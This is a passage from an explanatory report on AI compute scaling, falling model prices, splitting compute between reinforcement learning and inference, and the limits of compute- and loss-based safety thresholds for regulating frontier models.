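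A better training method can lower loss without a larger run. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (reported in a Chinese news story, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). A threshold found with last year's training method may therefore lie at a different level of compute this year. Planners need a new estimate of the compute for a domain when the method changes, even if the data stay the same.

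The same progress is visible in prices. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price at which a model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

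Roodman and Bye's price data fit poorly with Anderson's theory that the geometry of a domain determines how much computation its reasoning needs. Anderson expected shortcuts in law, where the geometry had become compact, and classed mathematics as a domain that resists compression. Yet the price of a given mathematics score fell 16- to 19-fold a year, faster than the 7- to 10-fold fall for games. Roodman and Bye didn't measure law, so its price may have fallen faster still. But if the geometry of mathematics is unchanging, that hasn't kept its price from falling.

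The price of using a model differs from the compute needed to train it, because prices also reflect profit margins, hardware, model size and the length of answers. Roodman and Bye found that the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of compute, so cheaper compute explains only a small part of the fall. The price of a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of performance. A developer who would need a much larger run to match a competitor's science score should therefore consider whether waiting a few months would make the same score far cheaper to offer.

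### Dividing compute between training and use

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute have different effects, so a developer can't freely substitute one for another. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. If a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 64 attempts at each problem, about 6% of the problems yield at least one success. At one success in 100,000 attempts, only about 0.06% do, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

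A domain below its threshold may therefore gain little from the later stages. If a model didn't learn about a court case in pretraining, it can't recall the case by reasoning for longer, and a majority vote over 128 answers only selects the most common guess. Procedures may be easier to improve, because a model can sometimes succeed by chance and build on that success. But in the mixture-of-experts models of Nakamura and colleagues, neither reinforcement learning nor majority voting reversed the loss in mathematical performance caused by too many experts. The developer should first decide what the model must learn in pretraining, then measure rare successes in the pretrained model before committing compute to reinforcement learning.

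Above the threshold, the best split of compute between training and inference depends on how quickly performance improves with each. OpenAI published two charts with o1, its first reasoning model, that plot accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, against compute. About 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep, so 100 times as much training compute would add roughly 30 percentage points.

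These slopes give a rough rule for dividing a budget. Suppose that the two effects simply add up, so that each tenfold increase in computation at use adds 30 points and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 15. Let R be the total spent on reinforcement learning, I the amount spent on each answer and Q the number of questions. The developer wants to maximise

30 log₁₀ I + 15 log₁₀ R, with R + QI fixed

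At the best split, moving a little compute between answering and reinforcement learning changes nothing, which requires QI = 2R. Two thirds of the budget should therefore go to answering and one third to reinforcement learning. The number of questions doesn't affect this split, but ten times as many questions on the same budget leaves a tenth as much compute for each answer.

The rule is only an illustration. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the straight lines must level off, and nobody has shown that the two effects are additive. The slopes also come from one model and one mathematics test. Mathematics suits both uses of compute because a program can check the final answer. Legal advice has no such check, so the training signal is less reliable and it is harder to pick the best of several attempts. In law, both slopes could be flatter, and more of the budget might belong in pretraining data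 or in tools that find relevant documents.

Pretraining is harder to include in the calculation. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but that this loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A complete plan therefore has to forecast the pretrained model's strength from compute, and then forecast the results of reinforcement learning from that strength. To fit the second forecast, a developer has to run the same reinforcement learning on several pretrained pilot models. If the larger pilots gain more from it, choosing the model that is best right after pretraining will lead to a model that is too small.

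### Safety limits stated in compute or loss

Some safety rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point. According to IT之家, McCandlish now says that rules based on this threshold alone can fail to cover capable models, and that they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers.

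A compute limit can identify developers with large resources, but no single number can show which domains a model has learned. In the biography experiments, adding 80,000 people to the dataset was enough to wipe out almost all of the model's recall, with no change in its size, number of training tokens or compute. A developer could likewise give a model specialised hazardous knowledge without using more compute, by concentrating or rewriting the relevant data.

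Compute limits become less informative as methods improve. If better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with a tenth of the compute, models that would once have exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP fall below it, and regulators have to keep lowering the limit. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that this undermines international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic was describing most of its 2026 models, so the most capable ones may still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Monitoring large clusters could still catch those leading models, but not the many capable ones just behind them.

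A limit on single runs also does not cover the experiments that make later runs more efficient. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so doubling research compute speeds up progress by 37%. Tadepalli concludes that his analysis favours rules that restrict research compute. Such rules would also cover the pilot runs that developers use to forecast dangerous abilities, so regulators would have to exempt safety tests or accept less warning.

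Pachocki instead proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has an advantage over FLOP counts because it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute, but it misses gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a loss limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher on Anthropic's index. According to oaoage, Anthropic also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

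Companies can't compare their losses directly either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120 nats. If one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75 nats. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text.

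Any limit also has to allow time for testing. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, which Cotra and Denain estimate at 0.156 a year, OpenAI's models would cross that range in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier rate. Even a well-chosen limit on average loss wouldn't show which domain was about to change. Regulators worried about one kind of knowledge therefore need developers to test for it directly, on models below the compute limit as well as above it. They also need developers to repeat the tests after reinforcement learning and with as much computation per answer as a determined user could pay for.
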